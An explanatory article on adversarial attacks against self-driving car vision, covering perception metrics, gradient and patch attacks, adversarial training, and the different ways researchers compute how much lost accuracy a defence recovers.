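# Adversarial robustness of self-driving car vision: measuring the accuracy recovered after an attack

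## What a self-driving car's vision must work out, and how it can be fooled

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately tampers with its input. In self-driving cars, it mostly concerns vision. Neural networks, programs that learn from many labelled examples, turn camera images into a description of the street, which the car uses to steer and brake. Small changes to an image, or a printed pattern in the street, can make a network miss a pedestrian or misjudge the distance to a van. People who build defences measure accuracy without an attack, under attack, and under attack with the defence in place. Many then report how much of the lost accuracy the defence recovers. The meaning of this figure depends on how accuracy is scored, which differs from task to task.

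Suppose a car is driving down a city street at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second. A pedestrian steps off the kerb 10 metres ahead, and another waits on the pavement. A van is parked 20 metres away. There is a junction 50 metres away, with a stop sign and a house behind it. The front camera records this scene as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue.

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception, describes the usual software as a chain of three modules. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, planning chooses a path, and control issues the steering, throttle and brake commands. Each module treats the previous module's output as correct. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Hamon and colleagues, 2021), a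 report for two European Union bodies, divides planning into choosing a route to the destination, then a manoeuvre such as stopping and waiting until the way is clear, then an exact trajectory. If perception misses a pedestrian on the road, the planner has no obstacle to avoid, and if it detects one that does not exist, the car may brake hard unnecessarily.

Some cars instead use networks that map images directly to driving commands, with no hand-written planning rules in between, as Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) note in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*. Cars also differ in how much they depend on cameras. Gupta and Passerone's (2026) survey of car vision, *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, lists 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no laser scanner (lidar) for Tesla, and 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars for Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi.

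### Finding objects

An object detector takes an image and returns a list. Each entry has a rectangle (the bounding box), a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In the street scene, a good detector returns two pedestrians, a van and a stop sign.

Evaluators check a detector's box by comparing it with one a person has drawn. They use intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box around the nearer pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Many benchmarks count a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. KITTI, an older driving benchmark, requires 0.7 for cars.

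The usual score for a whole detector is mean average precision (mAP). It combines precision, the fraction of the detector's boxes that are correct, with recall, the fraction of real objects that it finds. Say the detector returns three pedestrian boxes: a correct one with confidence 0.9, a false one around a litter bin with 0.6, and a correct one with 0.5. Going down the list from the most confident box:

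| Boxes counted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 2/2 |

Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, here 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.83. The mAP is the mean of this score over all classes. If vehicles score 0.90 and signs 0.70, the mean of the three scores is 0.81. Real benchmarks pool the boxes from thousands of images before calculating average precision, and their rules vary. Some average the result over several IoU thresholds. The nuScenes benchmark matches objects by the distance between their centres on the ground, and publishes a second score, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which also accounts for errors in size, direction and speed. Because of these differences, mAP scores from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

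mAP can also mislead as a measure of safety, because it can fall equally for a missed pedestrian and for a phantom one that causes a needless stop, which are very different events on the road. If an attack deletes the third box, the detector misses a pedestrian and average precision falls from 0.83 to 0.5. If the attack instead adds a phantom pedestrian with confidence 0.95 and leaves the other boxes alone, average precision also falls to 0.5.

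### Labelling every pixel

A bounding box always contains some background and cannot capture the shape of a road or pavement. Semantic segmentation instead labels every pixel of the same image with a class, such as road, pavement, pedestrian, vehicle or sky. The planner can use these labels to tell where the car may drive and where the drivable surface ends.

The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, evaluators count the pixels that have this label in both the prediction and the human annotation, and divide by the number that have it in either. Then they average over the classes. Suppose a strip of ten pixels has six of road, two of pavement and two of pedestrian, and the network labels all of them correctly except one pedestrian pixel, which it labels as road. Road scores 6/7, pavement 2/2 and pedestrian 1/2, for an mIoU of 0.79. If an attack makes the network label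 the second pedestrian pixel as road too, the pedestrian score drops to 0 and the mIoU to 0.58, although 80% of the pixels still have the right label. Small classes count as much as large ones, which is one reason researchers prefer mIoU to a plain count of correct pixels. In a full benchmark, though, evaluators add up each class's pixel counts over all the images before dividing, so missing one small pedestrian hardly changes the score.

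### Estimating distance

Depth estimation gives a distance in metres for every pixel. With two cameras side by side, the system can calculate distance largely from geometry. From a single image (monocular depth estimation), the network must rely on learned cues, such as the apparent size of a van or the point where its wheels meet the road. Evaluators usually take the true distances from a laser scanner.

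Two scores are most commonly used to measure errors in the estimated distances. The absolute relative error divides each pixel's error by the true distance and averages the results. The root mean square error (RMSE) squares the errors in metres, averages them and takes the square root. Suppose the network puts the pedestrian at 12 metres instead of 10, the van at 18 instead of 20, and the house at 45 instead of 50. The relative errors are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.13. The squared errors are 4, 4 and 25, which average 11, so the RMSE is the square root of 11, or 3.3 metres. The house accounts for most of the RMSE, while the pedestrian accounts for half of the relative error.

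These are errors, so lower is better, the reverse of mAP and mIoU. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports both kinds of score for the same models. As the images were disturbed more strongly, mAP and NDS fell, while RMSE and the mean absolute error in metres rose. The choice of depth score also matters. If an attack makes the pedestrian in the example appear 20 metres away, the estimate is off by 10 metres, which the car covers in one second. The relative error triples to 0.40, but the RMSE only doubles, to 6.6 metres.

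### Adversarial examples and ordinary bad conditions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output, while keeping it close to the original by some measure. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues write the altered image as x = x₀ + δ, where x₀ is the original and δ is the perturbation, and require the size of δ to stay below a limit ε, called the perturbation budget. Size often means the largest change to any single colour value. A budget of 8/255 then lets each value move by at most 8 steps on its scale of 0 to 255, so a red value of 120 in a pedestrian's coat could end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A person would still see a pedestrian. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the earliest known attacks of this kind to 1988 and the first adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004. It reports that in 2013 two groups independently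 discovered that an attacker can compute such changes from a model's gradients, which describe how the output responds to each part of the input.

Fog, glare and dirt on the lens also cause errors. Dede and colleagues mention rain, the sudden light at the end of a tunnel, and a stop sign half covered in snow. Gupta and Passerone treat such conditions as factors that can strengthen or mask an attack, not as attacks themselves. They ran a general image classifier on one picture of a vehicle with simulated weather. Fog changed the label to "trailer truck" and snow changed it to "geyser". They present this only as an illustration, since the classifier was not trained for driving. Fog occurs independently of the network, whereas an attacker searches the changes allowed by the attack budget for one that does the most harm. A network can therefore perform well in fog and still fail under a perturbation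 too faint to notice.

The line between an attack and ordinary image degradation is not always clear. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes an attack that uses scratches on the camera's optics. The scratches look like ordinary wear and stay with one car rather than at one place in the street. The "attacks" in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* include Gaussian blur and motion blur, which cameras also produce with no attacker present. Recovering accuracy after a blur is different from recovering it after a perturbation that someone optimised against the network, even where two papers use the same word for both.

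### What the attacker knows, reaches and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and parameters. NIST calls this a very strong assumption but justifies it as a way to test a system against the worst case. NIST's definition also covers adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence as well. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs to the model and read its answers, either with confidence scores or as labels alone. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries to fool a classifier. Attackers can also avoid queries by training a substitute model, attacking it with full knowledge, and using the result on the real target, where it often works too. Grey-box attacks fall between the two, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

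A digital attack changes pixel values after the camera has recorded them. It can spread a faint perturbation over the whole image, but the attacker needs access to the car's data. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists one method that intercepts camera images before the operating system processes them. In a physical attack, someone sticks a printed pattern on an object such as a stop sign or the back of a van, or projects light onto it. The printed pattern, called an adversarial patch, is easy to see and is limited in area rather than in how much it can change each pixel. It has to keep working as the car approaches and the distance, angle and light change. A detector is harder to fool than a classifier under these changes, because the attacker has to fool the detector on many candidate boxes at different scales.

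Researchers disagree about how much this limits physical attacks. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which altered stop signs misled a network only from certain distances and angles, and did not reliably fool object detectors. They respond that those experiments used simple printed signs, that later attacks handle changes of viewpoint, and that the threat is critical. Evidence from real roads is limited for both positions, and only 15 of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed include real-world tests.

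Attacks also differ in their aims. An untargeted attack is meant to cause any wrong output, while a targeted attack is meant to cause a chosen error, such as reading the stop sign as a speed limit. For detection, Khan and colleagues add attacks that hide an object, create a false one, or shift a tracked object's box, so that the pedestrian on the road seems to stand on the pavement. An attacker may have similar aims in the other tasks, such as getting the pedestrian's pixels labelled as road or increasing the van's estimated distance.

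All of this concerns the images that reach a trained network. Gupta and Passerone list two other attack surfaces in a car's vision system, the training data, which an attacker can poison, and the model, which an attacker can copy or corrupt. They judge the input to be the most exposed in practice, since a printed patch costs little and requires no access to the car's software. Research has also concentrated on the input. In the survey by Khan and colleagues, which also covers lidar and radar, the input is the target in 41 of the 48 studies.

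### The driving datasets

Four public datasets supply most of the test images:

- **Cityscapes**, the standard set for segmentation. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, collected stereo video in 50 cities and labelled 5,000 images finely and 20,000 coarsely.
- **KITTI**, recorded in and around Karlsruhe with stereo cameras and a laser scanner, and common in work on depth and detection.
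- **BDD100K**, 100,000 short driving videos from the United States, by day and night and in varied weather.
- **nuScenes**, 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with six cameras, five radars and a lidar on the car.

According to Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview*, its images show only daytime scenes in good or medium weather, so a network's clean accuracy on them does not measure how well it sees at night or in bad weather. Khan and colleagues similarly criticize the field's heavy use of KITTI because it does not capture how heavy rain or fog affects a sensor.

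## How test attacks are made, and how models are trained on them

Researchers usually make a test attack by searching for the change to an image, within the perturbation budget, that most increases a network's error. In adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, they run the same search during training and train the network on the altered images. Researchers first developed both methods for image classification, where a network gives one label to a whole picture, and much of the evidence about them still comes from that task.

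### The attack as an optimisation problem

The search needs a single number for how wrong the network is. This number is the loss, which ordinary training pushes down. For a classifier it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. For a picture of a pedestrian, a network that gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. The attacker leaves the network alone and changes the image to push the loss up:

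maximise L(f(x₀ + δ), y) over δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here f is the network, y is the correct label, and δᵢ is the change to one colour value. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the loss for the label they want the network to give. Detection, segmentation and depth estimation use their own losses, but the search works the same way.

A change of 8 steps out of 255 can be enough because many tiny changes add up, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a network's score for a label is a weighted sum of the input values. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With an average weight size of 0.001 and an ε of 8/255,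 the score shifts by 4.7, enough to multiply the odds between two labels by more than 100. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and would typically shift the score by about 0.01.

### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, applies this idea to a real network in one step. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each colour value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. Then the attacker moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

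x = x₀ + ε · sign(∇L)

With a budget of 8, a colour value of 100 becomes 108 if the gradient is positive and 92 if it is negative. The result must be a valid image, so the attacker clips each value to between 0 and 255, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. A value of 252 can therefore rise only to 255.

FGSM takes little computation, but the gradient describes the loss only near the original image. After a large change to all the pixel values, it may no longer point toward higher loss. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that a larger budget hardly helped the attacker on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. FGSM caused errors on about 63 to 69% of the images for budgets from 2 to 32.

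Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a step takes a value outside the budget, the attacker moves it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the "projection" in the name. For a colour value of 100, a budget of 8 and a step of 2, the allowed range is 92 to 108, and a run might go like this:

| Step | Direction that raises the loss | Value after the step | Value after clipping |
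|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | 102 | 102 |
| 2 | up | 104 | 104 |
| 3 | down | 102 | 102 |
| 4 | up | 104 | 104 |
| 5 | up | 106 | 106 |
| 6 | up | 108 | 108 |
| 7 | up | 110 | 108 |

The direction changes at step 3 because all the other values in the image have also changed, and this value's effect depends on them. At step 7 the value has reached its limit, and clipping stops it from moving further. Attackers often start from a random point within the budget rather than from the original image.

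### Patches that work from many viewpoints

A patch optimised for one exact image usually fails once someone prints it, or once the distance, angle or light changes. Expectation over transformation deals with this by optimising the average loss over many simulated views:

maximise the average of L(f(t(x₀, p)), y) over transformations t

Here p is the patch, and each t places it in the scene with a random distance, angle, brightness and so on. Suppose one pattern raises the loss by 5 from one viewpoint and not at all from nine others, while a second pattern raises it by 2 from each of the ten. The averages are 0.5 and 2, so the search keeps the second pattern.

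A patch optimised over many simulated views can also survive printing, which shifts colours and blurs fine detail. If the simulated views include similar changes, a pattern that depends on the exact values of single pixels fails in most of them and adds little to the average. The search therefore moves towards features that remain after these changes. It covers only the conditions that someone thought to simulate, so a patch that works in simulation may still fail on a road.

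### Attacks without access to the model

All of these methods need the network's gradients, so they are white-box attacks. Most published tests use white-box attacks. *Safety in Embodied AI* lists 29 attacks on camera-based perception, of which 20 are white-box.

How well an attack made on a substitute network transfers to the real target depends on both networks. Goodfellow and colleagues compared two classifiers of handwritten digits, one ordinary and one trained on FGSM attacks. FGSM images made against the ordinary network produced an error rate of 89.4% on that network and 19.6% on the trained one. Images made against the trained network produced an error rate of 40.9% on the ordinary network and 17.9% on the trained one. The trained network was therefore fooled slightly more often by images made against the ordinary network than by images made against it directly, which shows that the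 direct FGSM attack had not found the worst case.

Attacks can also fail almost completely to transfer from one model to another. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) found that attacks made on vision transformers did not fool ResNets, an older convolutional design, and vice versa. A defence that resists attacks made on one substitute model may therefore still fail against attacks made on another.

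Query attacks use only the target model's outputs. Practical methods change many colour values at once and keep the changes that raise the loss, because changing each value separately and measuring the effect on the confidence score would take more than 150,000 queries per step for a 224 by 224 image. Square Attack, for example, tries random square-shaped changes. Other methods evolve a population of candidates. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used such a search in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* to generate images that two classifiers label differently. The search tried 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds and used only the classifiers' output probabilities.

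Query attacks are useful even to researchers who have full access to the network, because some defences make its gradients useless without making it any harder to fool. A gradient attack then fails and the defence looks strong, but a query attack can still succeed. An adaptive attack, designed around the particular defence, tests it more directly.

### How the settings change the score

When an attack fails on an image, a better attack might still succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the network's worst-case accuracy, and the gap between the two depends on the attack's settings.

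The budget has the most obvious effect, so an accuracy under attack means little unless the budget is given with it. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) tested an ordinary vision transformer against 40 steps of PGD at four increasing budgets. Accuracy fell from 77.6% without an attack to 55.4%, 24.6%, 10.2% and 1.0% as the budget grew.

For a patch, the budget is its size. A larger patch gives the attacker more values to change and may also cover more of the object. The same patch fills about a quarter as many pixels when it is twice as far from the camera. Results for patches of different sizes or at different distances are therefore not directly comparable.

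An attack with too few steps may not use its whole budget. With three steps of 2, a value that starts at 100 can reach only 106, even though the budget allows 108. PGD can also get stuck at a change that no small step improves, so researchers run it again from other random starting points and count the image as a failure if any run succeeds. Extra restarts can therefore only lower the measured accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images. The loss levelled off after a small number of steps, and the final values were all close together. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

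The attacker's choice of loss can matter too. If a network is almost certain of the right label, the cross-entropy is close to zero and so is its gradient. Rounding can then make the gradient exactly zero, which leaves the attacker with no direction to follow. A loss based on the difference between the network's raw scores for the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label avoids this problem.

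Because any one attack can miss weaknesses that another would find, most researchers now also report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists these as two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, a method that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack. Reznik and colleagues report the accuracy of four robust ImageNet classifiers under both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack, at a budget of 4/255. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-101 from 46.5% to 42.2%, and that of the best model, a Swin-L transformer, from 63.9% to 62.3%. Across the four models, PGD alone had overstated accuracy by 1.6 to 4.3 points.

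The difference can be much larger for other kinds of attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested classifiers of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten classes, by changing at most 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels. One network trained specifically on attacks of this type scored about 75% under some attacks and about 35% under others with the same 20-pixel limit.

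### Training on attacked images

The obvious defence is to train the network on such images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit classifier on a loss that gave equal weight to clean and FGSM-attacked images, and its error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with two types of random noise of the same size hardly helped, giving error rates under FGSM of 86.2% and 90.4%. Random changes almost never point in the harmful direction, so this training includes few difficult cases.

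Mądry and colleagues turned this into a general method by stating the aim as one problem with two parts:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the change to each training image that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which searches for network weights θ that keep the loss low even on these changed images. In practice, for each batch of images, the computer runs PGD on every image against the current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked images. The attacks have to be new each time because a change that fooled the network before an update may no longer fool it afterward.

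Adversarial training does not guarantee that every attack within the budget will fail. A low loss would guarantee this if the inner search always found the true worst case, but PGD only approximates it. Adversarial training was still a large improvement. This paper's CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks it was tested against, and 64% under transfer attacks.

### What the training costs

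Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, calculate that the usual ten steps multiply the computation in each training iteration by nine. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite a range of 3 to 30 times for the whole training.

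Researchers can save computing time by using fewer attack steps during training. On ImageNet, they often use three steps instead of ten, as in *Generalist++* (2025). Wang and colleagues compared one step with three in the last phase of training. Using three steps doubled the computation in that phase and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 50.6% to 52.5%, but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%.

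Training with only one step carries a bigger risk, catastrophic overfitting, in which the network can suddenly learn to resist that single step but lose its resistance to longer attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) found that one of the strongest fast methods failed in half of its runs. With a safeguard added, it did not fail in any of four runs and reached 50.5% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The only method that scored higher in the comparison used several steps and several times as much computation. The risk seems to grow with the budget. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a one-step method nearly matched ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, at a budget of 8/255 (22.7% against 23.8%). At 32/255, the one-step method's score fell to zero, while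 PGD training kept 4.1%.

Even multi-step training can go on for too long. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows a network whose accuracy on attacked test images peaked soon after epoch 100 and then dropped, even though it was still training on attacked images. More varied data helps. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a transformer on CIFAR-10 alone and reached 77.2% accuracy on clean images and 56.9% under 40-step PGD. When computer-generated pictures made up nine tenths of the training data, accuracy rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. This suggests that a small labelled driving dataset such as Cityscapes could limit what adversarial training achieves, though a result on tiny photographs cannot confirm it.

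The trained network also tends to do worse on ordinary images. It has to give the same answer for every version of an image within the budget, so it cannot rely on faint patterns that an attacker could erase, even when these patterns are useful. This loss is often hard to see because papers do not report how well the same network would do with ordinary training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, made the comparison for 186 robust models from RobustBench, the main public leaderboard. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the robust models lost an average of 7.6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. For about half of the models, Bunzel had to use a related design because no figure existed for the exact one, but every match on ImageNet was exact.

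Car computers often run compressed networks. In *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems*, Savva, Demirel and colleagues (2026) note that adversarial training becomes much less effective when engineers convert a network's parameters from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers. A score measured on the full-size network may therefore overstate the robustness of the version in the car.

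### Attacks missing from the training

Adversarial training mainly protects against the kind of change used in training. The usual budget, called ℓ∞, limits how much any single colour value can change. An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of all the changes instead, so an attacker can change a few values a great deal. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, a Swin-B transformer trained on ℓ∞ attacks kept 56.2% accuracy under those attacks but only 23.9% under ℓ1 attacks. Their largest model, with a billion parameters and over a billion training images, kept 71.0% and 46.7% respectively. Scale helped with both attacks, but a large gap remained.

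Attacks on a few pixels show the same weakness more clearly. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the strongest 20-pixel attacks reduced accuracy to under 10% on a network trained to resist ℓ2 attacks, which limit the overall size of the change.

A driving model's good results against faint changes spread over the whole image give little reason to expect it to resist a patch, which makes a large change to a small part of the image. Developers can train the model on patches as well, but they have to decide in advance which sizes, positions and shapes to include.

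### The best robust classifiers

Classification gives a useful point of comparison for the harder tasks in driving. These are some of the best published results under AutoAttack:

| Benchmark and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leaderboard's best, in Bunzel | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Transformer by Wu and colleagues | 95.8% | 75.0% |
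| ImageNet, 4/255 | Leaderboard's best, in Bunzel | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Largest model by Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen well above the 46% of 2017, but the best networks still misclassify about a quarter of the images, even with only ten labels to choose from. On CIFAR-100, the leaderboard's best model is only 44.8% accurate under attack. The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, so it may miss more recent progress.

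A high score also does not mean that a network classifies images as people do. Reznik and colleagues showed 60 people images, each designed to make two robust classifiers disagree, and asked them to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched the people's choices about half the time, no better than chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched a participant's choice at least 85% of the time.

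A score of 100% is not a realistic goal either. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on CIFAR-10, and the curves they fitted to the results level off at about 90% accuracy under attack. People also scored about 90% on the attacked images in a small test, and matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ calculations, about a billion times as many as the researchers used for their best model. On such small pictures, a change of 8/255 per colour value sometimes makes a horse stop looking like a horse, but the benchmark still counts "horse" as the only correct answer.

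## How a recovery target is calculated, and why research programmes use one

A recovery target sets how much of the accuracy lost to an attack a defence must win back. A project might promise to recover 75% of the loss. To check this, reviewers need three scores in the task's metric. Clean accuracy is the undefended network's score on unattacked images, and attacked accuracy is its score on attacked ones. Defended accuracy is the score under attack with the defence in place. Researchers combine these scores in several ways, which can give widely different percentages for the same defence.

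### Six measures from one test

Suppose a network correctly classifies 90 of 100 photographs of traffic signs, and an attack makes it misclassify 60 of those 90, leaving 30 correct. A defence corrects 52 of the 60 but causes errors on 2 of the other 30, so the network gets 80 right under attack. On the unattacked photographs, the defence causes 3 new errors.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
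|---|---|---|
| Recovered share | (defended − attacked) ÷ (clean − attacked) | 50/60 = 83% |
| Retained share | defended ÷ clean | 80/90 = 89% |
| Relative gain | (defended − attacked) ÷ attacked | 50/30 = 167% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | successful attacks ÷ attempts | 60/90 = 67% |
| Recovery rate | images restored ÷ images successfully attacked | 52/60 = 87% |
| Lost prediction rate | clean images the defence makes wrong ÷ all clean images | 3/100 = 3% |

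The recovered share is closest to the wording of a recovery target. It is 0% if the defence gains nothing and 100% if it restores the clean score. It can be negative, if the defence does further damage, or exceed 100%, if the defended system beats the original network's clean score. Rearranging the formula gives the score that a project has to reach:

required defended accuracy = attacked + target × (clean − attacked)

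A 75% target in the example would require 30 + 0.75 × 60 = 75 correct photographs.

The retained share leaves out the attacked accuracy, so it can be high even when the defence does nothing. If an attack lowers accuracy from 90% to 85% and the defence has no effect, the retained share is still 94%, while the recovered share is 0%.

*Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) defines the recovery rate as the number of images that a defence restores, divided by the number on which the attack succeeded. The report was written for GuardAI, a European Union project on the security of AI in cars, drones and mobile networks. The recovery rate leaves out the images on which the attack failed, so it misses any harm that the defence does to them. This is why the recovery rate in the example is higher than the recovered share.

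Pikoulis and colleagues rank defences by the difference between the recovery rate and the lost prediction rate. SaliSAM, a method that finds adversarial patches and paints over them, had a recovery rate of 86% and a lost prediction rate of 1% on one set of photographs of people. The difference gives a spoiled clean image the same weight as a restored attacked one, although a car would normally process far more clean images than attacked ones. For object detection, the recovery rate also needs a rule for partial success, such as whether an image counts as recovered if an attack hides five pedestrians and the defence brings back four.

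The ASR depends on which attempts the researchers count. In the example, it is 67% if they attack only the 90 photographs the network got right before the attack. If they attack all 100, it is 60% or 70%, depending on whether they count the 10 existing errors as failures or successes of the attack.

The loss of accuracy also cannot be inferred from the ASR. In a test on drone images, Pikoulis and colleagues placed white squares on the objects, then checkerboard squares of the same size. The detector's average precision fell from 0.993 to almost the same level in both cases, 0.356 with the white squares and 0.343 with the checkerboards, but the ASR was 30% for the white squares and 43% for the checkerboards.

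### Equal gains, unequal recoveries

It is easy to mistake a relative gain for a recovered share. Consider two defences for a segmentation network with a clean mIoU of 0.90, each tested against a different attack:

| | Attacked mIoU | Defended mIoU | Relative gain | Retained share | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First defence | 0.30 | 0.80 | 167% | 89% | 83% |
| Second defence | 0.15 | 0.40 | 167% | 44% | 33% |

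The relative gain is the same because both defences multiply the attacked score by the same factor. But the first defence recovers 0.50 of the 0.60 lost to the attack, while the second recovers only 0.25 of 0.75, which leaves the network with less than half of its clean mIoU.

The two measures are related by a simple formula:

recovered share = relative gain × attacked ÷ (clean − attacked)

Converting between a relative gain and the share of lost accuracy recovered requires both the clean and attacked scores. Pikoulis and colleagues report that LightPure, which removes attacks from road images before segmentation, raised mIoU by up to 167% for the drivable area and up to 27% for lane lines. The smaller gain does not necessarily mean a smaller recovery. For example, if the clean mIoU were 0.80 and an attack reduced it to 0.60, restoring it to 0.76 would be a 27% gain but would recover 80%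 of the loss.

Strong attacks can make the relative gain undefined. An undefended CIFAR-10 classifier in the same report scored exactly 0% under four of the seven attacks tested, so calculating the relative gain would mean dividing by zero. In these cases, the recovered share is still defined and equals the retained share.

### When the score is an error

Depth scores measure errors, so the subtractions change places:

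recovered share = (attacked error − defended error) ÷ (attacked error − clean error)

Suppose a network's distance estimates are off by 2 metres on clean images, 8 metres under attack, and 3.5 metres under attack with a defence. The attack added 6 metres of error and the defence removed 4.5 of them, so the recovered share is 4.5/6, or 75%. The remaining error is 1.5 metres above the clean level, which is coincidentally also a 75% increase. A researcher could also truthfully report the same result as a 56% cut in error, from 8 metres to 3.5.

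The recovered share also depends on which error score the researchers use. In the street scene from the first section, an attack made the pedestrian, who is 10 metres away, appear to be 20 metres away instead of 12. Say a defence brings the estimate back down to 14 metres and the other estimates stay the same:

| Score | Clean | Attacked | Defended | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute relative error | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 75% |
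| RMSE | 3.3 m | 6.6 m | 3.9 m | 83% |

Recovery is higher when measured by RMSE than by relative error because the defence reduced one very large error. The same defence, tested on the same images, would therefore meet an 80% target set on RMSE but miss one set on relative error.

### What research programmes specify

In their overview of the GuardAI project, Savva and colleagues use "robustness" for resistance to adversarial perturbations and "resilience" for the ability to recover. Pikoulis and colleagues add that a car's perception should stay usable under realistic attacks and, where full recovery is impossible, fail in predictable and controllable ways. A recovery percentage doesn't measure how predictable or controllable failures are, since two systems with the same score can fail very differently.

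GuardAI runs from October 2024 to September 2027. No numerical recovery target appears in the overview, on GuardAI's website, or in the project's entry in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. The figures for SaliSAM and LightPure are results that did not have to reach a set threshold. The project does plan to develop standardised metrics and evaluation protocols, which are intended to support future certification of AI systems.

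The planned measures also vary between GuardAI's applications. For drones, Savva and colleagues list the time from detecting an attack to countering it, the rate of successful defence, and false positives and negatives. For cars, their examples include the mean time to detect an attack, and false positives and negatives. The car measures show how quickly and reliably a car detects an attack, but not how much accuracy it regains afterward. The vehicle tests GuardAI describes include attacks on perception models, such as jamming a lidar, so the project could measure recovery there too.

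AITHENA, another European project, does set numerical targets for perception, though not for recovery from attacks. It works on AI for automated driving that people can understand and trust. Arnautovic, Bassoumi and colleagues (2024), in *Testing and evaluation methodology for AI-driven CCAM systems*, give these targets, among others:

| What the system must do | Target |
|---|---|
| Detect road users and traffic lights | mAP 0.7, IoU 0.7 and F1 score 0.9 |
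| Detect pedestrians | at least 95% accuracy |
| Cope with sudden pedestrian movements and complex traffic | at least 90% accuracy |

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, which is high only if both are high. The general detector has to meet its three targets on both simulated data and existing datasets, and the two sets of results may differ by at most 10%. The pedestrian tests include blocked views, contradictory sensor readings, sensor failures and bad weather. None of the targets applies under an adversarial attack.

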